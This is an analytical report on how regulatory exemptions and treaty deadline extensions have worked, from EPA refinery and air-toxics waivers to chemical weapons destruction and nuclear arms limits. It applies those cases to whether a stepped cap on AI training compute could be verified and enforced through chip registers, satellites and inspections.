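Biomass Magazine's *EPA proposes 2 options for reallocating waived 2025 RFS blending obligations* reports that the agency followed up on 13 October by proposing either to split the amount between the two years or to put it all in 2027. It invited comments until 4 December. BIC Magazine's *EPA proposes full reallocation of refinery biofuel exemptions* (2026) gives the amount as the full 1.76 billion, but this seems to include the 990 million that other refiners were already covering. The article also quotes Geoff Cooper, the head of an ethanol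 trade association, who believes most of the exemptions were unjustified but accepts that the plan would help offset the lost demand.

Such a correction still leaves fuel producers with some of the cost of old exemptions. *More to come on EPA's approach to SREs* (2025), from the farmers' group Minnesota Corn, reports that EPA decided not to make up for the exemptions for 2016 to 2022 because the old credits had little use left.

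The exemptions also disturb the credit market, since one decision can remove the need for more than a billion credits. EPA complained in August 2026 that misleading reports about its plans had caused large price swings, and said people might be trading on inside information. Any scheme that combines tradable permits with discretionary exemptions will have this problem, because traders can profit from knowing an official's private opinion of a petition.

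Exempt amounts of methyl bromide shrank every year because growers gradually found alternatives. Refineries have no comparable alternative. Those that cannot blend enough fuel themselves have to buy credits every year, and a small refinery will usually remain small, so an exemption that depends on hardship can last as long as the quota.

### Exemptions by email

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act limits hazardous air pollutants such as mercury and benzene. The president can exempt a site for up to two years, and renew the exemption a year at a time, if he determines that the technology to meet the limit "is not available" and that the exemption serves national security. The Act requires no application, hearing or independent study for an exemption. It also doesn't require the president to consider whether a company tried to comply, which the car law required of EPA.

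In March 2025 the administration invited companies to apply for exemptions by email by the end of the month. Olalde (2026) obtained 3,000 pages of the correspondence for *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules*. EPA passed the requests to the White House, which by May 2026 had exempted more than 180 sites in 38 states and Puerto Rico. EPA confirmed that its air-quality experts played no meaningful role in deciding who qualified. ProPublica put the total at about 200 by mid-July, and found proclamations full of errors and one exemption for a factory that does not appear to exist.

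The most obvious doubt is whether the technology was really unavailable. The coal plants received their exemptions in April 2025, more than two years before their new limits were due to take effect in July 2027. Earthjustice's *Trump Halts Clean Air Laws For Most of the Country* counts 68 exempted coal plants and argues that the necessary controls were already in wide use. Earthjustice represents opponents of the exemptions in court, but its argument is hard to dismiss because the government published no engineering evidence for each site. The New York Times' *These Companies Avoided Clean-Air Rules. It Took a Single Email* identified 15 coal plants whose representatives had sent an email, and all 15 got an exemption.

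Medical sterilisers are a closer case. About 90 plants in the United States sterilise medical equipment, many with ethylene oxide, which causes cancer. A 2024 rule required them to cut emissions by about 90% within two years. Truthout's *New Lawsuit Challenges Trump’s Exemptions for Polluters* (2026) reports that many companies had begun to install controls and monitors when the government offered exemptions. About 40 plants took them. A White House spokesperson said the rule would have forced plants to close and disrupted the supply of medical equipment.

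A shortage of sterile equipment would do serious harm, and suppliers of pollution controls may not have been able to serve every plant within two years. But these concerns would justify extra time only for plants with unfilled orders, not for every plant that asked. The offer also put plants that had already paid for controls at the disadvantage Leventhal had feared for Ford.

Environmental groups have challenged the exemptions industry by industry:

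| Exempted sites | Challenge |
|---|---|
| Coal plants | A court paused one suit in September 2025, and an appeals court suspended another in October |
| Chemical plants | Suit filed in October 2025; both sides have asked for judgment without a trial |
| All eleven American coke-oven plants | Suit filed in December 2025 |
| 40 sterilisers | Suit filed in January 2026 |

The chemical case has gone furthest. Bloomberg Government's *Justice Department Urges Dismissal of Pollution Exemption Suit* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the government asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the Clean Air Act bars such suits. The plaintiffs asked for judgment in March, according to NRDC's *Texas Environmental Justice Advocacy Services v. Trump*, and the government replied with its own request in the Justice Department's *Defendants’ Reply Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2026).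 No court appears to have ruled in any of the suits on whether the exemptions are legal.

NRDC explains that the court in the coal case relied on EPA's assurance that it would complete a repeal. If officials use a two-year reprieve to abolish the limit, the companies that asked for more time will never have to comply. The coke-oven exemption, described in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Greater Birmingham Alliance to Stop Pollution v. Trump*, covers every plant in the country, so it already has much the same effect as a temporary repeal.

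### The Acid Rain Program

When coal burns, the sulphur in it forms sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. In 1990 Congress ordered power plants to cut their emissions in two phases. The first began in 1995 and covered 263 generating units at 110 of the dirtiest plants. The second began in 2000 and covered nearly all large plants that burn fossil fuels. The final cap was 8.95 million tons a year, roughly half of what power plants had emitted in 1980.

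Each plant received a fixed number of allowances, and each allowance permitted it to emit one ton. The number depended mainly on how much fuel the plant had burned in the late 1980s. In the first phase, the government multiplied this by 2.5 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat, and in the second by 1.2 pounds. A plant that had burned 40 trillion Btu a year would get:

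40 million × 2.5 pounds = 100 million pounds = 50,000 tons

In the second phase the plant would get allowances for 24,000 tons. It could install equipment to remove the sulphur, burn cleaner coal, run less, or buy spare allowances from another plant. It could also save allowances for later years.

At the end of the year, the plant had to hand over one allowance for every ton it had emitted. Monitors in the smokestack measured emissions continuously. If a monitor broke down, the rules required a substitute figure that was usually higher than the plant's real emissions and increased the longer the failure lasted. Plants therefore had a reason to repair monitors quickly.

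A plant without enough allowances to cover its emissions owed $2,000 for each excess ton, adjusted for inflation, and lost one of the following year's allowances for each of those tons. If the plant with 24,000 allowances emitted 30,000 tons, it could buy the missing 6,000 allowances for $900,000 at $150 each, a typical price in the 1990s. Otherwise, it would owe $12 million and lose 6,000 of the next year's allowances. EPA did not have to prove that the plant was at fault or set the size of the penalty.

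The second part of the penalty protects the cap, because a power plant that paid the fine still had to make the cut a year later. Under the Clean Cloud Act, by contrast, a data centre could pay a fee instead of cutting its excess emissions.

Congress made concessions but limited them in advance. Plants that installed equipment to remove at least 90% of the sulphur could get two extra years, with allowances for those years drawn from a reserve of 3.5 million. Once the reserve was empty, no other plant could get more time. Politicians also fought for additional allowances for plants in their states, which affected which companies paid. But once the law fixed the final cap, an additional allowance for one plant had to come from another.

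### Compliance and cost

In 1995 all 445 units in the programme, including some that had joined early, held enough allowances to cover their emissions. They emitted a total of 5.3 million tons and had allowances for 8.7 million. In later years a few plants fell short and paid the fine, but compliance stayed above 99%.

Companies complied early because they could save surplus allowances for the stricter second phase. By the end of 1999 they had saved more than 11 million. They then used these up, so emissions stayed above the final cap until 2007. This did little harm, because cutting a ton of sulphur dioxide early is usually at least as good as cutting it late.

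The cuts also cost less than the several billion dollars a year that many people had forecast. In *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* (2000), Curtis Carlson, Dallas Burtraw, Maureen Cropper and Karen Palmer estimated that the programme would eventually cost about $1 billion a year if plants made full use of trading, compared with about $1.8 billion for the same cut under a uniform limit on emission rates. But they found that plants missed many trades that would have saved money in the first two years, and that much of the fall in costs came from cheaper low-sulphur coal and better technology, which would have lowered costs under other rules too.

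A later study, *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits of the Acid Rain Program* (2018) by Ron Chan, Andrew Chupp, Maureen Cropper and Nicholas Muller, estimated a smaller saving of about $210 million in 2002. It also found that trading had moved emissions to places where they harmed more people. Health damage was $2.4 billion higher than it would have been if each plant had kept to its own allowances.

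Emissions trading assumes that a ton of pollution does equal harm wherever a plant emits it. Allowances for training compute would need a similar assumption, which could fail more badly because a developer could buy many small allowances and combine them into one very large run.

A law that stops officials from loosening a schedule may also stop them from tightening it, and this was another weakness of the programme. EPA wanted deeper cuts as evidence grew that sulphur pollution was deadlier than Congress had believed, but the law had fixed the cap. In 2005 the agency tried to make plants in eastern states surrender more than one allowance per ton, and an appeals court rejected the plan in 2008.

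### What else differed besides the exemptions

It would be easy to conclude that automatic fines work and exemptions do not. But the four rules asked for very different things:

| | Cars | Small refineries | Toxic-air limits | Sulphur dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required change | 90% cut in about four years | A share of renewable fuel every year | Varies; about 90% in two years for sterilisers | Roughly 50% below 1980, in two phases over ten years |
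| Means available at the start | Promising but unproven | Credits on the market | Disputed, but in use at some sites | Well known |
| Who could give relief | EPA, later Congress | EPA | The president | Congress, in the original law |
| Relief given | Repeated delays for the whole industry | 186 of 231 petitions since August 2025 | About 200 sites | Extra time from a fixed reserve |
| Result | Main limits met in 1980–81 | Relief continues | Too early to know | Compliance above 99% |

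Technology is probably the largest difference. In 1990 power companies already knew how to remove sulphur from smoke and where to buy cleaner coal. Railway deregulation in the 1980s had made coal from Wyoming cheaper to transport, and Denny Ellerman and Juan-Pablo Montero showed in 1998 that this had begun to reduce emissions before the first deadline. In 1972 no carmaker had a catalytic converter that had lasted 50,000 miles. An automatic fine might have made the carmakers try harder to develop one, but it would not have given them the technology.

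The number of companies also mattered. EPA could fine one power plant without affecting the electricity supply because hundreds of others were complying. It could not close General Motors, which employed hundreds of thousands of people, and Congress might not have let it collect a heavy fine from the company either.

Lawmakers are more likely to include an exemption when they expect compliance to be difficult or when the industry is politically strong. Both conditions make delay more likely even without an exemption, so a simple comparison of laws with and without exemptions would lead us to attribute all of the extra delay to the exemptions.

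Comparisons within one programme avoid some of these problems. The refinery cases are the most useful because the hardship test stayed the same while the number of exemptions went from 35 for one year to none, then back to dozens. The refineries cannot have changed that much, and the difference came mainly from what officials believed about fuel prices and whom they wanted to help. A company deciding whether to prepare therefore had as much reason to consider the next election as its own costs.

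## What happened when states missed deadlines for destroying weapons?

Russia finished destroying its chemical weapons five years after the last deadline the Chemical Weapons Convention allowed, and the United States finished eleven years after it. Both did so under inspection, and neither was penalized. Syria did more damage to the treaty by keeping weapons it had never declared.

### Ten years to reach zero

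The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997. It bans chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they own, under the eyes of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The main schedule covers Category 1, which includes mustard agents and the nerve agents sarin and VX. FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a copy of the rules kept by the Federation of American Scientists, gives four steps, each a share of what the country declared:

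| Share destroyed | Deadline for original members | Russia reached it | United States reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | April 2000 | 2003 | On time |
| 20% | April 2002 | 2007 | On time |
| 45% | April 2004 | 2009 | 2007 |
| 100% | April 2007 | September 2017 | July 2023 |

The required pace of destruction rises from about 10% of the stock per year before the 20% deadline to 18% per year at the end. Governments needed the slow start to build special plants, because the treaty forbids them to dump the weapons in water, bury them or burn them in open pits. Equal percentages also let countries with large stocks keep their lead, but only for a time, because every schedule ended at zero.

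A country that expected to miss an intermediate deadline could ask for more time if it did so at least 180 days beforehand. It had to explain why it needed the extension and how it would meet the next deadline, which did not move. An extension therefore left the total work unchanged but required the country to destroy weapons faster afterward, which was less believable if it was already in trouble.

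To extend the deadline for the final step, a country had to apply at least a year in advance. It had to say how long an extension it wanted, explain why in detail and submit a detailed plan for destroying the remaining weapons. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council made a recommendation, and the conference of all members decided. Any extension had to be the minimum necessary and could not run beyond 29 April 2012. During the extension, the country had to report every 90 days.

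These rules resemble OSHA's temporary variance, except that the Convention left the acceptable reasons for delay open.

### A deadline that the applicants were unlikely to meet

On 8 December 2006 the conference gave the two large owners, the United States and Russia, the latest date the treaty allowed. OPCW's *Request by the United States of America for Establishment of a Revised Date* (2006) repeats the duty to report every 90 days and includes a request for the Council to review progress. OPCW's *Proposal by the Russian Federation on Setting a Specific Date for Completion* (2006) accepts a Russian application from 2001, together with an updated destruction plan, as meeting the treaty's requirements. At the same meeting, the conference moved Russia's deadline for destroying 45% of its stockpile to the end of 2009.

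Russia could meet the first of its two new deadlines and still struggle to meet the second. It had declared about 40,000 tonnes. If it had destroyed 45% by the end of 2009, it would have 28 months to destroy the other 22,000 tonnes, or more than 9,000 tonnes a year. In 2011 it destroyed about 4,400. The United States had already told the OPCW in April 2006 that it did not expect to finish by 2012. The conference approved the 2012 deadline anyway because the treaty did not allow a later one.

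States with smaller stockpiles did better. *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Asada, 2014) reports that South Korea and India, each with an estimated 2,000 tons, received extensions to the end of 2008 and April 2009 respectively. Both finished early. Albania had only 16 tons and never asked for an extension. Two days before its 2007 deadline, it announced that it would be late, apparently because its incinerator had burned out, and it finished that July.

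Russia was late largely because it started late. It had no full-scale destruction plant when it joined, and its government was short of money in the 1990s. Foreign governments paid for much of the early work, and in 2002 the G8 countries promised to raise up to $20 billion over ten years for several kinds of disarmament, including this one. Russia then went from having destroyed 1% of its stockpile to 45% in six years. That fits the Chayes view that countries often fail to comply because they lack the means, although rising oil revenue helped too.

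The American delay fits neither theory neatly. The United States had the money and the expertise, and it gained nothing useful by keeping old poison gas. But Congress had banned the transport of the weapons between states, so each storage site needed its own plant. People living nearby objected to incinerators, and at two sites, in Colorado and Kentucky, the government agreed to neutralise the chemicals instead. Those plants started work only in the second half of the 2010s. A country's own environmental rules held up an environmental or safety measure it had already accepted, as also happened with Canada's last strawberry nursery under the Montreal Protocol.

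In 2011 the head of the OPCW told the conference that the reasons for the delays had not been foreseen when governments negotiated the treaty. But the negotiators had good evidence from the United States that ten years might be too short. A 1985 law had required the army to destroy most of the weapons by 1994, and Congress had already postponed that date before the treaty took effect.

### What the other members did about it

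By the end of 2011, according to the OPCW, the United States had destroyed 90% of its Category 1 stock, Russia 60% and Libya 54%. Libya's equipment had broken down that February, and then civil war and United Nations sanctions prevented repairs.

The treaty allowed the conference to suspend a member's rights, but Asada finds that the Executive Council did not consider this a viable option. It would have had to punish its two most powerful members for destroying their weapons too slowly, even though they were visibly doing the work. The American delegation had admitted in its *Address to the Sixteenth Conference of the States Parties* that the United States would probably be late, and had brought the Defense Department official in charge to explain.

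Five months before the deadline, the conference adopted a substitute for a new extension. Under OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), each late country had to:

- finish in the shortest time possible and name its own completion date;
- submit a plan showing how much it would destroy each year at each plant;
- report on progress at every regular Council session and at the yearly conference; and
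- invite Council members to visit its plants and, if possible, meet its legislators.

The OPCW's director had to report separately, using the inspectors' own figures. The three late countries kept paying for destruction and inspections. The decision attributed the delay to reasons unrelated to their commitment and did not call any of them non-compliant. Iran voted against it and wanted an explicit finding of non-compliance, a short time limit and a report to the United Nations.

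Iran had a point about the time limit, because a country that chooses its own deadline can choose an easy one. The United States chose September 2023. Russia chose December 2015, missed it and gave itself more time. When Russia finished on 27 September 2017, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said it had done so "ahead of schedule", according to DW's *Russia destroys last Cold War-era chemical weapons* (2017). That could only be true of a schedule Russia had set for itself. OPCW (2017) confirmed that Russia had destroyed a total of 39,967 tonnes of chemical weapons and congratulated it.

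The United States destroyed the last rocket in its chemical weapons stockpile on 7 July 2023, twelve weeks before the date that Israel National News says it had committed to. The final 10% of the stockpile had taken more than eleven years to destroy. OPCW (2023) puts the total destroyed by all countries at 72,304 tonnes.

### Does lateness count as failure?

*Train Wreck* (Koplow 2013) calls the US delays a blatant violation of one of the treaty's most fundamental provisions. An earlier draft argued that they were a "material breach", the most serious kind of violation, even without bad faith and though the remaining weapons had little military value. Koplow thinks the United States should have been censured, because it has a long-term interest in other countries taking their treaty deadlines seriously.

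That harm is hard to find in the record. No member left the treaty over the delays, and the Russians and Americans kept destroying weapons after missing the deadline. Most governments blamed the delays on technical and economic problems, according to CBW Events, a publication that follows chemical weapons diplomacy. Koplow may still be right about other treaties, since a government that wants to delay meeting another obligation can now point to two great powers that missed a deadline without penalty.

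The delay was tolerable partly because owners were restricted in what they could do with the weapons in the meantime. They had to keep them at declared sites and could move them out only for destruction. They could maintain the weapons but not replace the chemicals, and inspectors could seal the stores during inventory. At the end of 2011 Russia and the United States still had about 19,000 tonnes between them, and there was a real risk of leaks, but neither could quietly return the weapons to use. An AI developer given extra time to meet a training cap would not be similarly restricted if it could keep training above the cap during the extension.

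Syria's case shows that finishing a destruction schedule proves little if the declaration was false. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. In January 2016 the OPCW announced that all of it had been destroyed. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. The OPCW's Executive Council later concluded, in a decision reported by HSToday, that Syria must have failed to declare and destroy all its weapons. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation.

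So the members punished concealment and use, but not open delay. That was a sensible distinction, though Syria was also easier to punish because it had far less influence than the United States or Russia. Inspectors got proper access only after Syria's government changed. Eleven years after the country's first declaration, nobody had a complete list of what it should have declared. FDD (2025), a Washington policy institute, reports that OPCW teams visited nine Syrian sites in 2025 and that the organisation's head asked for new declarations.

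There are doubts about Russia as well. Britain says in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* that it and four other European countries have determined that the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with epibatidine in a Russian prison in 2024. A few doses of poison are not a military stockpile, and no inventory of 40,000 tonnes would have revealed them. But confirming that declared stocks were destroyed does not establish that no chemical weapons are left.

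### START I: three ceilings in seven years

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, known as START I, limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and the Soviet Union. The two signed it in 1991. It took effect in December 1994, after the Soviet Union had broken up, and its ceilings fell in three steps:

| Years after taking effect | Deployed missiles and bombers | Warheads counted on them |
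|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,100 | 9,150 |
| 5 | 1,900 | 7,950 |
| 7 | 1,600 | 6,000 |

Each side had started with more than 10,000 warheads, so the first step was a fairly small cut, and each could check that the other had made it before going further. If one side had cheated early, the other would still have had most of its weapons. This protection against cheating is a better reason for intermediate steps than the comfort of gradual change, and it applies to any limit between rivals.

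The two sides exchanged lists of missiles, launchers and bombers with their locations, told each other about changes, and sent inspectors to verify the lists on site. Satellites provided a separate check. Each side cut up the bombers it eliminated and left the pieces in the open where satellites could photograph them.

Warheads were harder to see, so the treaty assigned each type of missile a number of warheads and counted every missile of that type as carrying that many. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. The official totals could therefore differ from the real number of warheads, but both sides could calculate them in the same way. Training compute can also be calculated in an agreed way, but it is an imperfect measure of AI capability.

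Russia and the United States both met the final ceilings on time, in December 2001. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which had inherited Soviet weapons, gave them up entirely. The treaty had no extension procedure like the chemical one, and no state needed it. The steps alone do not explain this compliance, because Russia could not afford its old forces, the Cold War was over, and American aid paid for much of the dismantling. Cutting up a bomber is also easier than building a plant to neutralise nerve agent. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would call this a case in which good compliance is weak evidence about enforcement, because both sides already wanted fewer weapons.

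### The naval treaties: permission to build if others build

The Washington treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of the main naval powers by weight. It allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It also limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but not the number of cruisers a country could build, and the navies responded by building cruisers of the maximum size. A cap on individual training runs has the same weakness, because it doesn't limit how many runs a developer can do.

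The London treaty of 1930 closed that gap for Britain, the United States and Japan. France and Italy refused to join that part, and Britain worried that they would outbuild it. Article 21 therefore let a country bound by the limits exceed them if it thought construction by a country outside that part had materially affected its security. It had to tell the others how much extra it needed and why, and they could then increase their own fleets proportionately.

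This escape clause had an advantage over a feasibility exemption: a country could not qualify by failing to prepare, because the excuse depended on what another country had built. But each country judged its own danger, and one country's increase gave the others a right to build too. Britain used the clause in 1936 to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it was due to scrap. The 1930 treaty's schedule was also badly designed, because its total limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines applied on 31 December 1936, the day the treaty expired.

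By then Japan had walked out. A new treaty in 1936 kept the battleship limit at 35,000 tons, again letting members exceed it if an outsider did. When Japan refused to say whether it was building larger ships, Britain, France and the United States raised their limit to 45,000 tons in 1938. They were right to suspect Japan but underestimated the size of its ships. It had secretly begun building the *Yamato*, at about 65,000 tons.

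A clause of this kind probably makes it easier to join a limit, since no member has to stay under it while an outsider overtakes them. But one determined outsider can then loosen the limit for everyone. If a training cap had such a clause, a single large run in a country outside the agreement could legally allow members to resume their race. The 1930 rule that a member must state the size of its increase would at least give the others a specific figure to dispute. A stricter version could require independent proof of the outsider's run and restore the old cap after a fixed period.

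### American and Russian limits after New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, set lower nuclear limits of 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side. It had no intermediate ceilings and gave both countries seven years to reach the final numbers, which they did by February 2018. After more than a decade of inspections under START I, they may no longer have needed small steps to test each other.

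New START could be extended only once, for up to five years, and the American and Russian presidents used the whole extension in 2021. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would respect the treaty's limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, which ended the last binding limit on the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons.

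Russia had offered in September 2025 to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Even if both countries do so informally, neither has a right to inspect the other. They can still count silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile. Either country could add stored warheads to its existing missiles much faster than it could build new missiles.

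New START's fixed end date did not bring about a replacement treaty. It limited how long the parties could postpone a new negotiation, just as the 2012 deadline limited extensions for destroying chemical weapons, but both dates arrived before governments were ready. The chemical treaty handled this better because the duty to destroy the weapons continued after the deadline, whereas New START's limits expired with the treaty.

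### Why inspectors could check these limits

Limits were easiest to check when they applied to large objects. A battleship occupied a shipyard for several years while it was being built, and a missile silo cannot be moved. Chemical weapons are smaller, but states had stored most of them at a few dozen sites. Once states had declared those sites, inspectors could count the shells and watch them enter the destruction plant.

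Under the naval treaties, countries could count each other's ships more easily than they could check their tonnage. The treaties had no inspections, and Italy built cruisers well over the 10,000-ton limit while reporting that they complied. British dockyard workers found out about one of them, the *Gorizia*, when it came to Gibraltar for repairs in 1936. Outsiders have similar difficulty estimating an AI model's training compute from its test scores.

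Few countries owned the weapons, which also helped. Under New START, only two countries had to check each other. Eight countries declared chemical weapons, and two of them held more than 90% of the total, so the OPCW could learn each large programme in detail and keep inspectors at the destruction plants while they operated. The draft AI treaties that borrow from arms control would begin with similarly few parties, as long as only a handful of countries have large clusters of chips.

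Destruction was also permanent. The Convention defines it as an essentially irreversible process, so once inspectors had watched a tonne of sarin being destroyed, they never had to check it again. Under a training cap, inspectors would have to keep monitoring chips for as long as the cap lasted, because a chip that has just finished a legal run can start an illegal one the next day.

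## Could each step of a compute limit be verified and enforced?

Governments could probably enforce the early steps of a compute limit, when a training run at the cap would still need tens of thousands of chips. The later steps would be much harder to enforce, because a run at a low cap needs only a few hundred chips. No government appears to have the records, instruments or inspectors for either yet.

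### What an enforcer has to establish

At each step, an enforcer has to know where the chips are, who controls them, whether they are training a model or serving one to users, and how much training they have done. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the methods in eight proposals for controlling AI development. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of chip locations. Little of this is in place:

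| Question | Proposed means | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Registers, tracking from the factory, satellite images | Researchers have located sites with 15% of them |
| Who controls them? | Sales records, identity checks on cloud customers | Researchers know the owners of 78% |
| Are they training or serving? | Inspectors, cameras, power and network meters, mechanisms on the chip | Prototypes and demonstrations |
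| How much training have they done? | Repeating declared work, cryptographic proof | Developers' own figures, and reviews by invitation |

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies make them that officials could register each chip at the factory and follow it through packaging and delivery to a data centre. Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Epoch attributes about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. It has matched far fewer chips to a building than to an owner, but it looked only for large sites and relied on public sources, so a government that could demand sales records should do better.

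Cloud companies rent chips out, so an enforcer who knows who owns a chip may still not know who controls it. If a developer rents from several companies, each sees only part of the work. An enforcer would need cloud companies to check their customers' identities and pool what they know, but only two of the eight proposals include identity checks. Barnett wants governments to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steer those buyers towards renting. That would keep the hardware in fewer buildings but make identity checks more important.

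Inspectors can measure a building's power use and network traffic to tell training from serving. Chips that train a large model together exchange data constantly, while chips that answer users' questions mostly work in small groups. The difference is less clear in reinforcement learning, where a model produces many answers and then learns from them. Engineers are also working on mechanisms inside the chip that would report its location or stop it from running without a current licence. Barnett thinks these must advance well beyond prototypes, because they have to withstand attacks by a state that has the chips in its own buildings. If inspectors could not trust any of these methods, they could still have the chips switched off and check that they stayed off, but then nobody could use the chips for harmless work either.

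An inspector could ask the developer to record its work and save copies of the model during training, to measure how much training has taken place. The inspector would then repeat a few stretches on trusted chips to see whether the results matched, and compare the declared work with what the developer's chips could have done in that time. This comparison must be very accurate if the cap is low. At 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second each, 100,000 H100s can perform about 10^26 FLOP in 30 days. If the records account for 99% of that, the missing 1% is 10^24 FLOP, which is negligible under a cap of 10^26 but is as much as the largest run MIRI's treaty would allow. By comparison, the European Commission accepts compute estimates that are within 30%.

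Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about sites that inspectors already know. They argue that a lower cap does not by itself weaken the controls there, because inspectors monitor each chip and can cut the power to the whole building. However, cutting the power helps only if someone notices the missing 1%.

Whistleblowers could report what the instruments miss, and five of the eight proposals would protect them. Whistleblowers are most useful against large projects, because a small site has fewer employees who might object and fewer suppliers and neighbours who might talk.

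### The limit of 16 chips

Scher and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by requiring any group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, to be in a monitored facility. At the rate used above, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, or about two years by MIRI's faster estimate. An owner who kept to this chip limit could hardly finish a prohibited run before the model was out of date.

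The rule also makes a violation easier to prove. Inspectors who find 17 H100s in an unregistered building don't have to work out what the chips were doing, because having them there is itself illegal. With a cap alone, they would have to reconstruct a training run that might have finished months earlier.

The drawback is that the rule reaches far beyond frontier developers. University departments and medium-sized companies can afford 16 H100s, and they would have to move any cluster larger than that into a monitored building. Of the eight proposals, only this treaty requires owners to consolidate their chips in this way. Two others prohibit training only above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's cap, so they can leave much larger groups of chips alone.

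### The point at which enforcement breaks down

Koopmanschap and Barten define the "enforcement breaking point" of an enforcement method as the level of compute at which the method stops working. They divide enforcement into three tasks: controlling the chips inspectors know about, bringing new chips under control, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the cap falls.

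A worked example shows why. The number of H100s that can complete a run in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, is:

chips = cap ÷ (4×10^14 × 8.64×10^6)

The prices below use the 2025 figure of $500,000 for 16 chips:

| Cap (FLOP) | H100s needed for 100 days | Price of the chips | Chance of finding an undeclared site by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29,000 | $900 million | High, unless the owner hides it deliberately |
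| 10^25 | 2,900 | $90 million | Low |
| 10^24 | 290 | $9 million | Very low |

Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Their cooling equipment distinguishes them from other buildings of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that searched satellite images and found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that level. A site with 1,000 H100s has the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

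Electricity records have the same weakness. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough to inspect. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses also use about 0.1 megawatts.

Satellites would stop being reliable once the cap fell to about 3.5×10^25 FLOP, which 10,000 H100s can perform in 100 days. A cap that started at 5×10^26 and fell as fast as training methods improved would reach that level after 2.4 years if the yearly improvement were threefold, 1.5 years if it were sixfold, and about one year if it were sixteenfold. In each case, that is less than half the time the cap would take to reach 10^24. The real date would probably come sooner, because newer chips do more work per watt and a developer could train for longer than 100 days.

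The figure of 10,000 chips comes from a single study using public images, and intelligence agencies may well do better. But it also assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger ones would be hard to hide.

The falling price in the table may matter even more than the satellites. Few organisations can spend $900 million on chips for one project, so an enforcer could watch all of them. It would be harder to watch the thousands that could spend $9 million.

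Registering every new chip could make up for some of this, if it starts early enough. A hidden stock could not then grow, and officials would have to search for it only once. They should build the register before the first cut, while an undeclared cluster would still have to be large to break the limit. If they made the cuts first, they would be looking for much smaller sites, with more unregistered chips in circulation.

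### Could governments lose the ability to set a limit?

Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that governments that see no reason to restrain AI today may later want to but be unable to. He groups the causes into four categories: chips that nobody can track, training that needs less compute or fewer chips in one place, the creation of a dangerous model, and politics.

The obstacles to enforcing a compute limit differ in how easily governments could undo them. A government can change its mind about inspections or stand up to an AI company's lobbying. Recovering millions of chips that have spread to small owners in many countries would be difficult. Barnett considers better training methods almost impossible to reverse, because people cannot unlearn them.

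He puts dangerous models in the same class. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a handful can run it. The largest publicly downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Developers also save many copies during training, and even a company that deleted them all could not prove it had done so. An enforcer who discovers an illegal run after it has finished can punish the developer but cannot be sure that every copy of the model is gone, so inspections have to catch the run while it is happening.

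Barnett admits that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance. He concludes that governments should act early, but this argument is hard to test because it would support acting now in almost any year. It is also more about technology than politics. He thinks intrusive inspections are unacceptable to today's leaders, but that leaders might accept them to avoid a catastrophe, as Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of their nuclear forces. A serious accident could make restrictions easier to pass even as they became harder to enforce.

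Barnett's recommendations are easier to accept than his general argument. He wants governments to find out where existing chips are, keep chip production concentrated, pay for research into monitoring and require companies to report what their models can do. Most of this would also help to enforce export controls, so it would be useful even without a cap. His most contentious recommendation is that new chips should have to prove their location to work. Barnett thinks the costs of his programme would be relatively small, but customers may be reluctant to buy a chip that a foreign government could use to locate them. Koopmanschap and Barten left legal and commercial objections like this out of their analysis, but note that they could stop enforcement before any technical limit does.

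### What the European Union can enforce

The European Commission now has the strongest powers over frontier models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

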